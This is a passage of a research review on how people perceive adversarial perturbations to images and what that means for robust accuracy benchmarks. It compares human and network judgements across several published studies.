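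Elsayed's group held that the perturbations fooled hurried observers but left the true class unchanged, because people with unlimited time generally still name the object correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this with 50 people who could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked. Most answers were right, but the error rate was higher for attacked pictures (13.5%) than for the control (8.9%). The researchers accept that some of this effect may come from perturbations covering up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

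The main experiments avoid this problem by making the original object useless for the choice. In one, 389 people with unlimited time compared two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their answers for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted picture.

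Averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, people chose the copy that the attack predicted 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time (*d* = 0.18). A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that observers guess whenever they don't respond to the perturbation, people responded to it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

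Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, gave biases of 3 to 5 points and 5 to 7 points respectively. The perturbed copies that influenced people most also tended to influence a separate network most, although the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. People and networks must therefore both be able to use some of the information in these perturbations, so a perceptually adversarial feature can still influence people slightly.

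People may share more of these features with some networks than with others. Veerabadran's group used a convolutional network and a transformer to perturb the same photograph towards the same class, then asked 396 people which copy looked more like that class. They clearly preferred the transformer's copy (*d* = 0.91). The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges. But when the researchers tested the two networks separately, people's choices matched the convolutional network's perturbations 51.5% of the time and the transformer's 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

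### Guessing the network's label

Another way to test whether people can detect the features a network uses is to have them guess its labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people for the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to work out the labels. Several experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These images have no original for comparison, so they test whether people can find the network's features in a picture, but not whether people would notice a change.

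Zhou and Firestone showed people fooling images and asked them to choose between the network's label and a random alternative. People picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they had to choose among 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The researchers concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to this way of counting agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once, so the 88% includes people who matched it on only two pictures. By the same measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the network. They instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

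| Pictures | Number of options | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, with all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
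| Computer-rendered objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, so the original finding holds in a weaker form. The altered digits are the closest to ordinary adversarial examples, because each began as a recognisable digit, and agreement on them is only five points above chance.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the alternative labels they are offered. One fooling image, which the network labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. Almost anyone would prefer "volcano" to a random label such as "keyboard", but "table lamp" or "lighter" fits the curve just as well. Dujmović's group selected ten images and gave 100 people four plausible labels for each. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had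 chosen its label from a thousand with over 99% confidence, so it must have been using more than the colours and curves that people relied on.

People agreed with the networks only at chance level on new static-like patterns made to fool either AlexNet or ResNet-18, and no single image did significantly better. The researchers also tested pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were plausible. Features that many networks share, which Crawford's ensemble measure would attribute to the data, are therefore not necessarily features that people can identify.

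Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking *like* a dog, as a cloud can, and looking as though it *is* one, and this distinction fits both sets of results. A classifier has to choose one of its labels, so its output doesn't separate the two. People given a forced choice are in the same position, so their agreement with a network shows that they saw some resemblance, but not that they would have named the object unprompted.

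### Visible changes that leave the object alone

The photographs with an altered corner come from an attack that changes only about 2% of the pixels, in a small patch away from the main object. The patch is easy to see, and it can make a network label a daisy "jaguar". People matched these pictures to the network's label 73.5% of the time, and agreement was above chance for all 22 pictures. The developers of the attack had noticed that some patches look like miniature versions of the target class. In a similar attack by other researchers, a colourful sticker beside a banana makes networks label the image "toaster", and Zhou and Firestone say the sticker looks rather like a toaster.

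It's easier to place these patches in the table if we apply it to one feature at a time instead of to whole pictures. The toaster-like features are changed content that both people and the network detect, and the banana's features survive for people. The network's error comes from the weight it gives each set of features. People treat the sticker as a small extra object and still call the picture a banana. Applied to the whole picture, the table seems to class the change as perceptually adversarial, because the network's label changes and people's doesn't, even though people can see the toaster-like features too.

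A perturbation's size alone also doesn't determine whether people notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people rarely detected small perturbations but did much better at 8/255, which the paper describes as too noticeable for a fully successful attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that process both images and text, reports much lower detection rates. People who labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

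Those percentages are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Someone who flagged 27% of all images at random would get nearly the same result at 8 levels. In a second test, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. The experimenters told them that exactly half were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious, so the average had to be 50%. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures don't measure how often people would notice the attacks in ordinary use, but they show that perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

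Researchers disagree about why people miss or disregard the features that networks use. Zhou and Firestone point to the limits of the eye and the screen. Some famous perturbations are too small to change any pixel value a monitor displays, so failing to see them reveals little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, which people can see. Both explanations are probably right for different attacks, so a perceptually adversarial feature can be one that the eye does not resolve or one that people see and consider irrelevant.

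### Changes that people and networks share

When Gaziv's group made the perturbations with a robust network instead of a standard one, they had a large effect on people. With the group's best network, which had an $\ell_2$ training budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at an attack budget of 30. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine options. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people missed the original category, so short viewing time is unlikely to be the main cause.

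The attack needed a budget of about 9 before people named the target category in more than 10% of their answers, while blending the picture with a real photograph of that category needed about 47. Using the robust network was evidently a far more efficient way to change what people see. The method also worked on photographs from other sources, with success rates of 51 to 55%, and on pictures that began as random noise.

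People therefore largely share the sensitivities that adversarial training leaves in a network. However, they typically needed about twice the perturbation that a second robust network did for the same drop in recognition of the original category. More adversarial training also didn't always increase a network's influence on people. Networks with a training budget of 1 had much less influence than those with an intermediate budget, and networks with a budget of 10 had slightly less.

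Whether these participants were fooled is debatable. Elsayed's group define a mistake by the original picture's label, and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. That assumption is reasonable if people with time to look still give the original label. If most of them instead see a crab, it is hard to justify labeling the picture a dog. A network that also answers "crab" has then followed the picture's content, though a benchmark would count its answer as an error.

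Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found such cases in the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Their best robust network set a record at the time with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of those images and said how confident they were.

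An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images deceptive, because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The others were ambiguous, with no clear object of the original class.

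The group wanted to know how high robust accuracy could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted the loss with a formula. For perfectly realistic training images, it reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. $E$ corresponds to an accuracy limit of about 90%.

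The human study gave nearly the same figure: people's average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the limit is real and arises because the attack changes some images so that they no longer fit their labels. After removing the invalid images, they put human accuracy at 96.46% and the network's at 79.49%.

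The evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90% is weaker than the match suggests. Only three people rated the images, all from the team. Their figure implies that they got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images right, which the researchers describe as 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. They therefore also misread more than a tenth of the clean images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack can't account for all their errors. The attacked images were also designed to fool one network. AutoAttack would make different images for a better network, and a different share of them might be invalid. The study does show that even a budget as small as 8/255 can change the content of a small picture, and that 100% robust accuracy on this benchmark is not a sensible goal.

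### Changes that the network ignores

The deceptive images also show how a benchmark can reward the opposite fault, excessive invariance. To score 100%, a network would have to give the original label to about 280 pictures in which most of the human raters saw another class. Its labels would be perfectly stable within the budget but wrong about what those pictures now show.

The conflict doesn't depend on the training method. If a picture of a horse lies within the budget of a picture that people would call a deer, a network that gives the same label everywhere within that budget must mislabel one of them. A smaller budget removes the conflict for this pair, but the network can then switch labels in response to some changes that people ignore. Florian Tramèr, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues examined this trade-off between invariance and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations in a 2020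 paper.

Bartoldson's estimate also depends on how common excessive invariance is. The human raters looked only at images that had fooled the network. People might no longer give the original label to some of the 7,371 attacked images that the network labelled correctly. Each such image would be a case of excessive invariance and would push the human figure below 90.46%. Showing people a random sample of those 7,371 images would be an easy way to estimate how many such cases there are.

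An attacker can look for such cases directly by reversing the usual goal, making a large change to the picture while keeping the network's label the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that when researchers tried this on ImageNet, the resulting pictures transferred between architectures much less well than ordinary adversarial examples. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. According to the paper, whether robustness to small perturbations helps against these large ones is an open question, and no known study has systematically measured human responses to them.

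Work on model metamers supports this. A metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one, regardless of how it looks to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that how well people recognised one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. When people can't recognise a metamer, other networks usually can't either, so the invariance is mostly specific to the network used to generate the metamer.

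The largest recent test with people is Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, all trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that one network confidently assigns to class $A$ and the other to class $B$, by minimising

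$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x),$$

where $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ are the probabilities the two networks assign. They didn't alter photographs. Instead, they adjusted the inputs of an image generator, so that the results would contain object-like shapes and not noise. This gave 1,008 images covering eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes, so that every image received ten judgements.

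Each network agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The networks agreed with people no more often on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

An image like this can fall on either side of the table, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people see a lion and the network labels it a race car. Compared with a photograph of a real race car, the image looks different to people but gets the same label from the network, which is excessive invariance. Compared with a photograph of a real lion, it gets the same name from people but a different label from the network, as with a perceptually adversarial change. Both faults come from the same misplaced class boundary.

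The two networks being compared always disagree, so each answer a person gives matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' scores must average about 50% whatever people see. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. In simulations where the answers followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9%. None of the four came close with people's actual answers, so none had boundaries like people's.

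Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap probably overstates how much networks and people ordinarily disagree, because the researchers selected images on which robust networks disagreed but did not look for images on which people disagreed. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. That result is harder to explain away, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

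### How far a budget can stand in for a person

The definition of a robust feature refers only to allowed perturbations. The claim that people see no difference among them is separate and has to be tested empirically. It is approximately true when each pixel can change by only a few levels out of 255. People still almost always name the object correctly, and a bias of two points in a forced choice hardly affects the name they would give.

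For larger budgets, whether people's answers change depends on which perturbation the attacker chooses. At an $\ell_2$ length of 30, random noise and attacks on a standard network left people's answers almost unchanged, and blending in a photograph of another category did not make people choose that category. An attack of the same length on a robust network changed about 90% of their answers. No rule based on length alone can separate these cases. Lowering the budget until the attack on the robust network has no effect would also exclude many large perturbations that people ignore.

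The approximation also gets worse as networks improve. Once adversarial training has suppressed a network's fragile features, the attacks that still succeed are more likely to change what the image shows. That is why invalid images caused over a quarter of the remaining errors in Bartoldson's network. A fixed budget that works well for testing weak networks can therefore give misleading results for strong ones.

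Robustness to changes within a set budget guarantees nothing about changes outside it. Reznik's pictures show that robust networks can place their class boundaries far from where people do once changes exceed the budget. Patches, colour changes and unusual viewpoints also exceed the usual budgets, though people can still name the object easily.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images and leaving them out of the benchmark. This would help, but which images are invalid depends on the network under attack, so people would have to check the images again for each new record. The check should include attacked images that the network classified correctly, because otherwise it would miss images where the attack changed the content but not the network's answer.
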